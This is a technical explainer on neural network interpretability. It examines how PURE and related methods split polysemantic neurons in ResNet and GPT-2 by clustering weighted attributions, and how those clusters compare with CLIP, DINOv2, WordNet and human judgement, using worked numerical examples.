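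It can even obscure a difference that the other entries show. Suppose we give each attribution vector in the example another entry for the skip connection, 6 for the two images with sky and 0 for the others. The two dog images are now √38, or about 6.2, apart, while the dog and maze images that both have sky are still 5.1 apart, so k-means would again group the images by sky. Whether this happens in a real ResNet depends on how much the skip connection's contribution varies among a neuron's top images.

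In the supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse and colleagues are more specific, giving the layer under study as the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Taken literally, this means the output of the final convolution before the skip connection is added, so weight times activation accounts for all of it except the bias. But the classifier's final layer receives the output after the addition, so the attributions explain only part of its input.

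### The neurons PURE separated

Dreyer and colleagues present neurons 1929 and 1506 of ResNet-50 as clear successes. PURE splits one into lipstick and boars, and the other into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings. Lipstick and boars are plainly unrelated, but the two kinds of white spots look more like facets of one concept, and Dreyer and colleagues describe them as more related. PURE therefore separates facets of one concept as well as unrelated meanings, as the concept-vector method does.

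The top images for neuron 1381 split into printed letters and orcas, those for neuron 916 into bird wings and pairs of dogs, and those for neuron 915 into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Neuron 915 could be responding to stripes in both groups, since a badger's face and a hot dog with sauce both have long stripes in contrasting colours. Different upstream channels might still carry the black and white of the badger and the red and yellow of the sauce, which would be enough to produce two clusters of attributions.

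Other neurons seem to have a single meaning. Neuron 1498 responds to lines, neuron 712 to the structure of coral, neuron 1 to chains, and neuron 160 to the seashore. K-means splits these neurons' images into two groups as well, but they stand out because the groups are barely separated. Running PURE on neuron 1498 gives two virtual neurons that both represent lines.

The opposite problem occurs with neuron 1177, which seems to have three meanings. Two clusters can't separate all of them.

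Dreyer and colleagues also plot each neuron's 100 attribution vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that, like t-SNE, places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The maps make it easy to see whether the vectors form separate clumps, but they are only a rough guide because a flat map can't preserve all the distances between vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries.

Dreyer and colleagues chose most of these neurons (1381, 915 and 916) because their attribution vectors form especially distinct groups. They also picked five neurons at random, which better indicate typical results. They judged 162 and 1804 to have one meaning each, and the other three to be polysemantic. PURE separated the images of 1657 and 310 well, but 141 seems to have three meanings, which two clusters didn't separate properly.

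Three polysemantic neurons out of five is surprisingly many, given the few hundred that stood out by CLIP distances. If the true number were about 400 of the 2,048, or one in five, a random sample of five would contain three or more only about 6% of the time. The high count may be chance, but people may also be quicker to call a neuron polysemantic after seeing its images sorted into two groups.

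### The same product in language models

Dreyer and colleagues found that PURE's clusters match CLIP better than clusters of activations do, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The activation vectors come from the neuron's own layer and the attribution vectors from the layer below, so the layer changes along with the weighting. A cleaner comparison would cluster one layer's activations with and without multiplying them by the neuron's weights.

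*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) makes this comparison in GPT2-small, a language model that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). A neuron receives a vector for each token, multiplies each entry by a weight, and adds up the products. Foote keeps the list of products from before the addition and calls it a neuron embedding. PURE's formula gives the same products of weight and activation for a single linear layer.

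For each neuron, Foote ran 10,000 texts through the model and collected up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum known activation. He took the first 100 instead of the strongest 100 to include more of the neuron's weaker behaviours. He measured the distance between two embeddings by the angle between them, which leaves out their overall strength. He then merged similar examples with agglomerative clustering up to a fixed threshold, so the number of clusters could vary between neurons. One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, and the two about numbers of events lay close together in the hierarchy.

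Multiplying by the weights reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the median distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. But Foote measured each set of clusters with the same vectors he had used to form them. If a few of a neuron's weights are much larger than the rest, a few entries will dominate its weighted vectors, which could make the clusters tighter even if they don't match the neuron's meanings. Foote also reports fewer errors with the weighted vectors, but only as an informal impression.

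ReLU also gives individual channels a special role in a convolutional image classifier, while there is much less reason to treat the individual entries of the vector that enters a layer of GPT2-small as special. If we rotated this vector's coordinates and adjusted the weights to match, the neuron's total would stay the same, but the separate products would change, and the clusters might too.

One of Foote's neurons shows one behaviour almost 50 times as often as another, so a set of at most 100 examples would include only about two of the rarer behaviour. Agglomerative clustering can keep such a small group separate, but k-means with k set to 2 could well split the common behaviour instead, because splitting a large group often reduces the total spread more than separating two outliers does.

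## How attribution clusters compare with semantic similarity

K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, so two clusters of attribution vectors could reflect two meanings or an arbitrary split. Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE's clusters with CLIP embeddings, which PURE doesn't use, to check whether the images in each cluster are semantically similar.

### Measuring clusters with CLIP

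They crop each of a neuron's 100 top images to the region that activated the neuron, and compute the CLIP embedding of each crop. If eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of crops i and j, the distance between the crops is the straight-line distance

Dᵢⱼ = ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

The within-cluster distance is the mean of D over all pairs of images in the same cluster, and the between-cluster distance is the mean over all pairs in different clusters. A good grouping has a low within-cluster distance and a high between-cluster distance. The calculation needs only each image's cluster assignment, so it works for clusters from any method.

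Suppose a neuron has four top images, with these made-up distances between their crops:

| | Dog 2 | Maze 1 | Maze 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Dog 2 | | 10 | 11 |
| Maze 1 | | | 6 |

There are three ways to divide the images into two pairs:

| Clusters | Within | Between | Between minus within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dogs; both mazes | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Dog 1 and maze 1; dog 2 and maze 2 | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
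| Dog 1 and maze 2; dog 2 and maze 1 | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

If we pick one of the three at random, the expected difference is zero. The same applies to 100 images, because a random split gives every pair the same chance of ending up in one cluster. Both averages should therefore be close to the mean over all pairs, which is 8.3 in the example. A clearly positive difference shows that the clusters are related to how the crops look. This test is easy to pass, though, since sorting the images by colour would probably also give a clearly positive difference.

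The measure can also score a bad split above a good one. Suppose the top images are 50 dogs, 49 mazes and one aeroplane. Two images of the same kind are 5 apart, a dog and a maze are 10 apart, and the aeroplane is 15 from everything else. Separating the dogs from the rest gives a difference of about 4.9. Separating only the aeroplane from the other 99 images gives about 7.5, even though this leaves the dogs and mazes mixed. An average over thousands of neurons doesn't show how often this happens.

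### PURE against activations and DINOv2

Dreyer and colleagues used k-means to group each neuron's top images in three ways: by attribution vectors, by the activation vectors of the neuron's own layer (as O'Mahony and colleagues had proposed), and by DINOv2 embeddings of the crops. They then evaluated all three sets of clusters with CLIP.

In ResNet-101 with two clusters per neuron, the attribution clusters were better separated than the activation clusters and nearly as well separated as the DINOv2 clusters. Attributions also gave better separation than activations in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and with three, four or five clusters. Dreyer and colleagues plot the distances without printing the values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

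*PURE: Turning Polysemantic Neurons Into Pure Features by Identifying Relevant Circuits* treats the DINOv2 clusters as an ideal visual separation. They aren't a strict upper limit, since clustering the CLIP embeddings would normally score higher on a CLIP measure. PURE still comes impressively close to DINOv2, which was trained to place similar images close together and receives the crops, while PURE uses only the classifier's own channels and weights. PURE also needs less computation, because the DINOv2 clusters require a heatmap, a crop and a pass through a second network for every image.

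Using more clusters generally reduced the within-cluster distance, and often the between-cluster distance too. In the four-image example, giving each maze its own cluster reduces the within-cluster distance from 5 to 4. The between-cluster distance falls from 10 to 9.2 because the two mazes, only 6 apart, are now in different clusters. Dreyer and colleagues take the falling between-cluster distance as a sign that most neurons are fairly monosemantic, but a neuron with two meanings could show the same fall when the number of clusters goes from two to three.

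If most neurons do have one meaning, the averages may be a poor measure of how well a method separates unrelated meanings. They cover every neuron in the layer, and only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 stood out as likely polysemantic. The rest would have no separate meanings to find, but k-means still splits their images. A method could score well mainly by splitting those images by how they look, for example into close-ups and distant views of the same object.

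### Comparing distances pair by pair

Dreyer and colleagues also ran a test without clustering. They took each neuron's top 50 images, which form 1,225 pairs per neuron, or about 2.5 million pairs across 2,048 neurons. For each pair, they computed the distance between the CLIP embeddings, between the attribution vectors and between the activation vectors. They then measured how strongly the attribution and activation distances correlated with the CLIP distances.

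In all three networks, attribution distances correlated more strongly with CLIP distances than activation distances did. PURE's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from k-means or the choice of k.

The test has its own weaknesses. Dreyer and colleagues seem to have pooled the pairs from all neurons, so part of the correlation could come from differences between neurons. If one neuron's top images are nearly identical and another's are very different, both CLIP and attribution distances will tend to be small for the first neuron and large for the second. This raises the pooled correlation even if neither measure shows which of a single neuron's images belong together. The pairs also aren't independent, since each image appears in 49 of them. The standard errors, which come from dividing the distances into 30 subsets, may therefore be too small.

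### Where the clusters diverge from CLIP

Activation distances differ from CLIP distances for neuron 1028, whose activation vectors vary with aeroplanes and boats. The neuron's crops contain mostly vegetation, so CLIP places them close together. Attribution distances are closer to the CLIP distances than activation distances are.

Neuron 385 has the same problem as neuron 143. A single class dominates its images, in this case shoji (the paper screens in Japanese houses) rather than custard apples. The layer under study feeds the classifier's final decision, so photographs of the same class tend to produce very similar activations in it. Most of neuron 1147's images, by contrast, come from different classes, so nearly all the activation vectors are far apart and the clusters are noisy.

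Dominant classes also affect PURE. Many of the top images for neuron 614 show lacewings (a type of insect), and many for neuron 1055 show buckeyes (horse chestnuts). The attribution vectors within each class are so close together that PURE's clusters also disagree with CLIP's. Multiplying by the weights removes activity that doesn't affect the neuron, but photographs of one class can still be unusually alike in the channels that do affect it.

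### What the comparison leaves open

Part of PURE's advantage over activations may come from using the layer below rather than from the weights, because Dreyer and colleagues changed both at once.

Cropping also complicates the comparison. CLIP and DINOv2 receive crops, while Dreyer and colleagues compute activations and attributions from full photographs. For neuron 1028, the activation vectors reflect aeroplanes that are cropped out of CLIP's input. Part of the gap between activations and DINOv2 could therefore come from this difference in cropping. A fairer activation baseline would run the crops through the classifier, or use only the activations at the position where the neuron responds most strongly.

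The crops aren't fully independent of PURE either. They come from heatmaps, and the first step in computing a heatmap is much the same as PURE's attribution step. If this step attributes the neuron's activation to the wrong channels, the crop may show the wrong part of the photograph, and the CLIP distances may then agree with PURE because both reflect the same error.

No human judged these clusters. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume embeddings are a good indicator of what people find interpretable, and they suggest that future work use human feedback and controlled settings.

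### Comparing classes with WordNet

Hesse and colleagues compared attributions with WordNet path similarity, a measure of meaning that doesn't involve image embeddings. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, from general to specific. The path similarity of two nouns is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Two dog breeds listed under the same heading are two steps apart, so their similarity is 1/3. A digital clock and a cauliflower are many steps apart, so their similarity is much lower.

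As part of their method for splitting channels, Hesse and colleagues found channels in ResNet-50 that are relevant to at least two classes. For each of these classes, they averaged the channel's attribution vectors over the training images, then compared the two averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For channel 1660, the averages for "digital clock" and "cauliflower" have a cosine similarity of 0.47.

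They then plotted WordNet similarity against cosine similarity for every pair of classes that shared a channel. Almost all pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 had very low WordNet similarity. Two classes that activated a channel through clearly different upstream channels were rarely as closely related as two breeds of dog.

This supports the idea that different attributions go with different meanings, but it isn't an independent test of the 0.5 cut-off, because Hesse and colleagues chose that value by looking at the same plot. Most pairs of ImageNet classes are far apart in WordNet, so low similarity isn't surprising by itself, and the evidence depends on whether related classes are more common above 0.5. Hesse and colleagues describe an association between the two similarities but don't quantify its strength.

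WordNet can also be a poor guide to what a channel detects. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) describes a ResNet-50 that uses one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and komondors. Komondors are dogs, so they are far from mops in WordNet, but a channel that responds to the texture they share has one meaning. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this gap, describing WordNet as a proxy for semantic similarity, which is itself a proxy for visual similarity.

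### Do embedding scores match human judgement?

Two studies from 2025 compared embedding-based scores with human judgement. Both scored whole neurons, not the clusters within them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) score a neuron by the average similarity between the embeddings of its images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. To test the score, they showed people two grids, each with the 16 top images of one neuron, and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They did this for 1,000 pairs of neurons. Three of the 71 participants answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

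The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two neurons' scores were:

| Difference between the two scores | Pairs | Agreement with DINOv2 scores | Agreement with CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

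The rows group the pairs by their DINOv2 scores. The main text gives 93.5% for the last row instead of 100%, but both figures are high. CLIP and DINOv2 did about equally well, which suggests that the choice between them matters little for this kind of question.

For small differences, however, agreement was barely better than chance. The overall 79% also depends on the mix of questions, because Pach and colleagues deliberately included pairs with both small and large differences. The neurons came from CLIP itself and from sparse autoencoders, not from a ResNet classifier. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of units that are rarely active.

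Near-chance agreement on close pairs doesn't undermine an average over thousands of neurons, because random errors largely cancel out. A systematic error would remain in the average. If CLIP always places pictures of the same object together, every method that sorts by object will score higher, even for neurons that respond to something else. Participants' answers can't reveal this bias, because participants were also asked about similarity.

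The SemanticLens evidence is more relevant to PURE because it covers the second-to-last layer of several ResNets and uses cropped images. It isn't fully independent, since four of PURE's five authors also worked on SemanticLens. For SemanticLens, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues recruited more than 218 people online for three studies and reported correlations above 0.74 between their embedding scores and human answers.

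In one study, participants saw 20 crops from a neuron and chose whether they showed one theme, two, three or more, or none. The corresponding score is computed by splitting the embeddings into two clusters, summing each cluster, and subtracting the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues also tried measuring how much more alike the images are within each cluster than before the split, but this measure agreed less well with participants. That is a mild reason for caution about PURE's test, because its within-cluster distance relies on a similar idea.

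In another study, participants saw three sets of images, two from one neuron and one from another, and picked the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, while a rule based on embeddings was right more than 97%. The test was easy, because two neurons picked at random usually respond to quite different things. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues also kept only 59 of the 108 sets of answers. They sensibly dropped people who did little better than guessing, but they also dropped people whose confidence didn't fall as they rated the sets more similar. The second filter favours people who answer consistently, and may make human judgement look more orderly than it is.

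Based on these results, embeddings are a reasonable guide to whether a neuron's images seem to show one theme or several. Participants in both studies judged neurons without seeing PURE's clusters or activation clusters, so the results don't establish that people would prefer PURE's.

Other automatic measures don't always agree with each other. Bağcı and colleagues compared ways of splitting DINOv2's neurons, using an embedding score and a panel of three models that take images and text as input. Units from semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which rewrites activations as combinations of a set of patterns, did better with the panel, winning 78% of their comparisons against 67% for DUNE's. On the embedding score, DUNE came first with 65 and the factorisation came fifth with 51.

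The number of images may explain part of the disagreement. The panel saw only nine top images per unit, while the embedding score used 100, and a unit's top nine images can share one meaning while lower-ranked images show others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) similarly reports that a model judged fewer neurons monosemantic as the number of top images rose from 2 to 50. The gap between the study's two groups of neurons stayed about the same, though, so comparisons between groups may be more reliable than absolute counts.

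An embedding score can also be low for a neuron with a clear meaning. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that this happens when the items that activate a neuron fit one label but are spread widely across the embedding space. The same problem could affect image classifiers when a neuron responds to a shape that occurs in many objects. Dreyer and colleagues suspect this is the case for neurons 271 and 1032, on which PURE and CLIP disagree.

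## Why neurons for shapes and abstract patterns resist separation

Neuron 271 of ResNet-50 responds strongly to both toy windmills and dogs, so it looks polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that it has a single meaning, triangular shapes, which occur in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. Clustering its top images by CLIP embeddings puts dogs in one group and windmills in the other. PURE, which clusters attribution vectors, doesn't separate the dogs from the windmills because their vectors lie close together.

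Two other neurons behave similarly. Neuron 1032 seems to respond to lines spreading out from a centre, but CLIP groups the neuron's images by object, for example putting dogs together. For neuron 1121, CLIP puts monkeys together. Dreyer and colleagues don't say what neuron 1121's images have in common, and describe such neurons as abstract and difficult to understand. Without a candidate concept, it's hard to argue that CLIP grouped the images wrongly.

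The descriptions of neurons 271 and 1032 are also tentative, because they come from looking at crops and no reported experiment checks them. Dreyer and colleagues present all three neurons as examples of disagreement with CLIP, so these cases don't show how common such neurons are.

### Same inputs, different objects

A made-up triangle neuron shows how this can happen. It takes input from four upstream channels, with a weight of 1 for corners and edges and 0 for fur and plastic:

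| Image | Corner | Edge | Fur | Plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short dog ear | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Long dog ear | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Short windmill blade | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Long windmill blade | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying by the weights removes the last two columns. The short ear and the short blade then have identical attribution vectors, as do the long ear and the long blade. With two clusters, k-means therefore separates short triangles from long ones, and each cluster contains one ear and one blade.

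Grouping by length would score poorly on PURE's CLIP measure. Suppose CLIP places the two ears 5 apart, the two blades 5 apart, and every ear 10 from every blade. Grouping by length then gives a within-cluster distance of 10 and a between-cluster distance of 7.5, which is worse than a random split. Grouping by object gives 5 within clusters and 10 between them, so it scores better even though it ignores how the neuron computes its activation.

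Neuron 271 is further from any corner and edge detectors than the neuron in the example. It is in the second-to-last layer, many layers after any simple edge detectors, and its direct inputs are late channels that may respond to quite complex things. Its attribution vectors for dogs and windmills are close, which suggests only that much the same late channels activate it for both. Those channels might detect triangles, or they might themselves mix dogs with windmills.

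A neuron can also respond to the same shape through different upstream channels. If one channel detected ears and another detected blades, the attribution vectors would form two clusters even though every image contained a triangle. The badgers and hot dogs of neuron 915 may be an example.

Cropping probably widens the gap between CLIP and the attributions. CLIP receives loose crops, so a crop around an ear may well include most of the dog's head, and CLIP would then embed more of the dog than if the crop showed only the ear.

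### How much shape the embeddings capture

CLIP's training favours objects because captions usually name the main object and leave out most of its attributes. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that an image encoder has no access to the caption, so it does best by encoding what captions usually mention. They trained models on the same images with more or fewer attributes in the captions, and found that the gap in information between image and caption drives the bias towards objects.

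DINOv2 learned without captions, but it may have a similar bias. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), which compares brains and neural networks, describes DINOv2 embeddings as strong on categories and weak on the attributes that captions name. Only three of 15 attributes passed the paper's screening test for DINOv2: whether something is animate, its real size, and whether a scene is navigable. Ears and windmills might therefore score as no more similar under DINOv2 than under CLIP.

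The models can still use shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, arranged to look like, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both, which it can't do from the patches alone. A DINOv2 model recognised both images in 61% of pairs, and a model from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, did so in 78%. A transformer trained on labels, with about the same ImageNet accuracy as the SigLIP model, did so in 24%.

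A model can use shape to recognise objects without embedding different objects close together when they share a shape. For example, it can rely on pointed ears to identify a dog and still embed the dog far from a windmill. The embeddings do much worse when there is no familiar object to recognise. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) gave models a person's description of a tangram, a black figure assembled from seven flat pieces, and asked them to pick the right one out of 12. The best CLIP model chose correctly 26% of the time and the best SigLIP model 39%, compared with 77–80% for people and 8% for guessing. Many descriptions were metaphorical, so some of the errors may come from matching words to pictures rather than from the image embeddings.

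*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap in language models that accept images. The models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect at both.

An embedding may contain shape information even when distances between embeddings don't reflect it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of an embedding's entries, and these could identify which attribute belonged to which object in a scene. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that probes on many of 25 models, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, stayed accurate on images with altered textures. A straight-line distance counts every entry equally, so a few entries about shape can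 have little effect on it when many others reflect the object. For neuron 271, researchers could train a probe to recognise triangles and use its score instead of the raw CLIP distance.

A triangle neuron is plausible only if the classifier itself also represents shape. In an influential 2018 study, Geirhos and others concluded that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks mostly use texture, after testing them on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the textures in those images included pieces of outline and covered the background too. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. They disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, and weakened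 texture by smoothing fine detail with a filter that preserves edges.

| | Accuracy kept with local shape disrupted | Accuracy kept with texture weakened |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 76% | 95% |
| People | 76% | 98% |

Removing local shape hurt the performance of both versions of ResNet-50 more than removing texture did. The modern version used a training recipe that Dreyer and colleagues also cite for their ResNets, so it is probably similar to the network that contains neuron 271. These figures make a neuron for triangular shapes believable, but they describe whole networks and don't establish what any single neuron detects.

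Results for CLIP vary with the type of image encoder. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that when shape and texture conflict, a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 goes by shape 20.8% of the time, against 22.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), however, found a clear shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders as well. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it would be sensible to repeat PURE's comparison with several CLIP models. Choosing the model with the strongest shape bias wouldn't necessarily help, since Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images raised shape bias a lot but barely improved recognition of their rearranged objects.

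### Groups for people or for an account of the computation

Dreyer and colleagues leave open whether the goal should be to separate images by visual difference or by semantic difference "as seen by the model". The answer depends on how the groups will be used.

Someone reading an explanation of one prediction may prefer groups based on objects. If neuron 271 contributed to the prediction, the reader can locate "dog ears" in the picture more easily than the vaguer "triangular shapes". Objects are also easier to name consistently, which matters if a program has to label thousands of neurons. But object labels suggest a distinction the network may not make at this neuron. The next layer receives only the neuron's activation, so an activation of 8 from an ear has the same effect as an activation of 8 from a windmill blade.

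If neuron 271 really detects triangles, splitting it by object would misdescribe the computation. Someone tracing the circuit would list two features, each with its own connections, where the network has one. An engineer who tried to remove the supposed windmill feature would have to weaken the same connections that make the neuron respond to ears, so it would stop responding to both.

PURE defines its virtual neurons by the circuits that drive them, so its groupings are better judged by whether the network processes the images differently than by whether they agree with CLIP. Agreement with CLIP is still useful evidence for neurons such as the one for lipstick and boars, where the two standards probably give the same result. Where the results differ, a low CLIP score alone doesn't show that PURE's grouping is wrong. Labels for shape neurons can still include the objects, as in "triangular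 shapes, as in dog ears and toy windmills".

### One abstract concept, or two ordinary ones

Neuron 271 supports the more general argument that many neurons look polysemantic only because people lack a name for what they detect. English uses "know" where French uses *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places, so a French speaker might see two meanings in "know" that an English speaker may never have noticed. Similarly, a network's concepts need not match English nouns.

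The InceptionV1 unit 4a:406 shows why the meanings of a shape neuron can be hard to separate. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes it as apparently detecting upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. The images that activated it most showed the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle, and a circle seen at a tilt explains all three responses. The paper says that whether to call the unit a curve detector or a cup detector is a judgement call.

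The usual reply to the idea that a cat and car neuron detects a shared concept, such as sleekness, is that it should then also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. AISafety.info says that researchers have run such experiments and found that the neuron responds only to cats and cars, but it doesn't cite them. Olah and colleagues give more specific evidence. They report that the neuron's optimised visualisations contain the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, and the whiskers are hard to explain as a form of sleekness.

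This reply rules out sleekness, but not every other concept that cats and cars might share. No experiment could rule them all out, since someone can always propose another concept or define one as "cat or car". A proposed concept is only useful if it predicts the neuron's response to images other than those used to come up with it. By that standard, the cat and car neuron has two or more meanings until someone finds a concept that passes.

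If neuron 271 responds to triangular shapes of any kind, it should activate on the mountain tents, volcanoes and sailing boats in ImageNet. It could do so even if none of them appear in its top 100 images, because dogs may activate it more strongly. Measuring its activation on every image of a tent, and comparing that with its activation on similar scenes without tents, would be a better test than checking the top images. Since the neuron feeds the final layer, researchers could also look at its weight for each class. Large positive weights for toy windmills, pointed-eared dogs, tents and boats would be consistent with a triangle detector.

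Even if 271 passes, it and a few similar neurons in one network can't support the claim that many polysemantic neurons are like this.

### Testing a neuron with drawn shapes

Cammarata and colleagues faced a similar problem with 3b:379, a neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1. Many of the images that activate it most show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. They drew simple curves on a computer and varied the direction and tightness. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, even though they contained no clocks. The response persisted when they changed the colour or filled in the shape.

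They also drew angles, which share some line directions with curves, and gradually rounded them off. The neuron responded more strongly as the angles became rounder, which is evidence that it detects curves rather than corners. But barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so a reliable test needs many versions of each shape.

Testing neurons by showing them shapes is an idea from neuroscience. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* showed AlexNet 362 shapes first used on neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain, and reported similar responses to shape. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the curve test on features from sparse autoencoders and found detectors for curve orientations that no single neuron covered.

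The same approach could test whether neuron 271 detects triangles or has separate meanings for dog ears and toy windmills:

| Test image | If it detects triangles | If it detects dog ears and toy windmills |
|---|---|---|
| Bare triangle | Strong response | Weak response |
| Silhouette of a pointed ear | Strong response | Probably weaker than to a photograph |
| Pointed ear with a brick texture | Strong response | Weaker response |
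| Ear with fur but a rounded tip | Weak response | Some response |
| Tent or slice of pizza | Strong response | Weak response |

A strong response to a bare triangle would be good evidence for the triangle explanation if circles and squares drawn in the same style don't also produce one. A weak response would be harder to interpret, because drawings look very unlike the photographs the network trained on, and a neuron this late in the network may need shading or surroundings as well as an outline. Photographs of tents and pizza slices avoid this problem.

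A silhouette should show only the ear, since a neuron for dogs might respond to the outline of the whole animal. The smoothing filter that Burgert and colleagues used is a reasonable way to reduce texture. It roughly halved their measure of texture and kept about 80% of their measure of shape. Shuffling pieces of the image would be a poor choice here, because every cut adds straight edges and corners.

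Image generators can produce more natural test images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) turned a description of each monkey neuron into 15 varied prompts, generated images from them, and checked whether the neuron's activity changed as the description predicted. It also rotated the images, because some of these neurons respond only to lines at a particular angle. A triangle neuron might likewise respond only to triangles that point upwards.

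Another option is to edit a real photograph until the neuron's activation falls. *DiG-IN* (2023) did this for a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", and the sand disappeared. If the same procedure rounded off a dog's ears and left the rest of the animal unchanged, the neuron would depend on the points of the ears rather than on the whole dog. The test would need repeating on windmills, where it should also round off the points of the blades.

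Researchers could also compute the attribution vector for each test image. If a bare triangle, a dog and a windmill all activate the neuron through the same upstream channels, it becomes much more plausible that the neuron has one meaning, triangles. The neuron could still respond twice as strongly to furry triangles as to others, in which case neither "triangles" nor "dog ears and toy windmills" would describe it fully.

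## Deciding how many meanings a neuron has

K-means can't determine how many meanings a neuron has, because the user sets the number of clusters in advance. Dreyer and colleagues use two clusters in their main experiments. This produces at least one mixed cluster for each of neurons 1177 and 141, which seem to have three meanings each, and splits the seashores of neuron 160 into two groups.

The lowest total squared distance that k-means can reach falls with every extra cluster, so it can't determine the number of clusters either. For the attribution vectors of the two dogs and two mazes in the earlier example, it is 27 with one cluster, 2 with two, 1 with three and 0 with four. Picking the lowest total would put every image in its own cluster. A user can look for the point where the total stops falling steeply, which is clearly two clusters here, but with real images the total often falls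 gradually.

A wrong number of clusters also distorts the measure that Dreyer and colleagues use to find polysemantic neurons. They split a neuron's crops into two clusters and subtract the CLIP distance within clusters from the distance between them. Suppose crops with the same meaning are 5 apart and crops with different meanings are 10 apart. A neuron with two meanings then gets a difference of 5. If a neuron has three equally common meanings, two of them end up in the same cluster. The within-cluster distance rises to about 7 and the difference drops to about 3, so the neuron looks less polysemantic than the one with two meanings. Neuron 1177 fits this pattern, since its crops are far apart overall but not much closer together within each of the two clusters.

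### Stopping at a distance

O'Mahony and colleagues, and later Foote, set a threshold for merging clusters instead of fixing the number of clusters, so the same threshold can give one cluster for one neuron and three for another.

Choosing the threshold isn't easy, partly because the height of a merger depends on more than how different the clusters are. O'Mahony and colleagues use a merging rule called Ward linkage. In standard software, merging clusters of m and n images whose centres are a distance d apart then has the height

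h = √(2mn / (m + n)) × d

Suppose the centres of the dog and maze clusters are 5 apart. If one neuron's top images are 50 dogs and 50 mazes, the clusters merge at a height of about 35. If another neuron's are 95 dogs and 5 mazes, they merge at about 15, even though the centres are the same distance apart. A threshold of 20 would separate the clusters in the first neuron but not in the second. The height also rises with the total number of images, so a threshold tuned on 100 top images is too low for 200.

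Strong activations also increase the distances between vectors. Foote avoids this by comparing angles, and Bağcı and colleagues scale every attribution vector to length 1 before clustering.

### The silhouette score

Another approach is to try several numbers of clusters and keep the one that scores best. The usual score is the silhouette. For each image, let a be its mean distance to the other images in its own cluster, and b its mean distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The image's silhouette is

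s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An image's score is close to 1 if the image is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, about 0 if it lies between two clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster. The whole grouping's score is the average over all images.

For the neuron with three equally common meanings, 5 apart within a meaning and 10 apart otherwise, the averages are:

| Number of clusters | What the clusters contain | Average silhouette |
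|---|---|---|
| 2 | One meaning alone, the other two together | 0.33 |
| 3 | One meaning each | 0.50 |
| 4 | One meaning cut in half, the others whole | 0.33 |

The silhouette is highest at three clusters, which is the correct number. However, it can't be computed for a single cluster, because b requires a second one. A neuron with one meaning therefore gets at least two clusters unless the user adds a rule for rejecting low scores.

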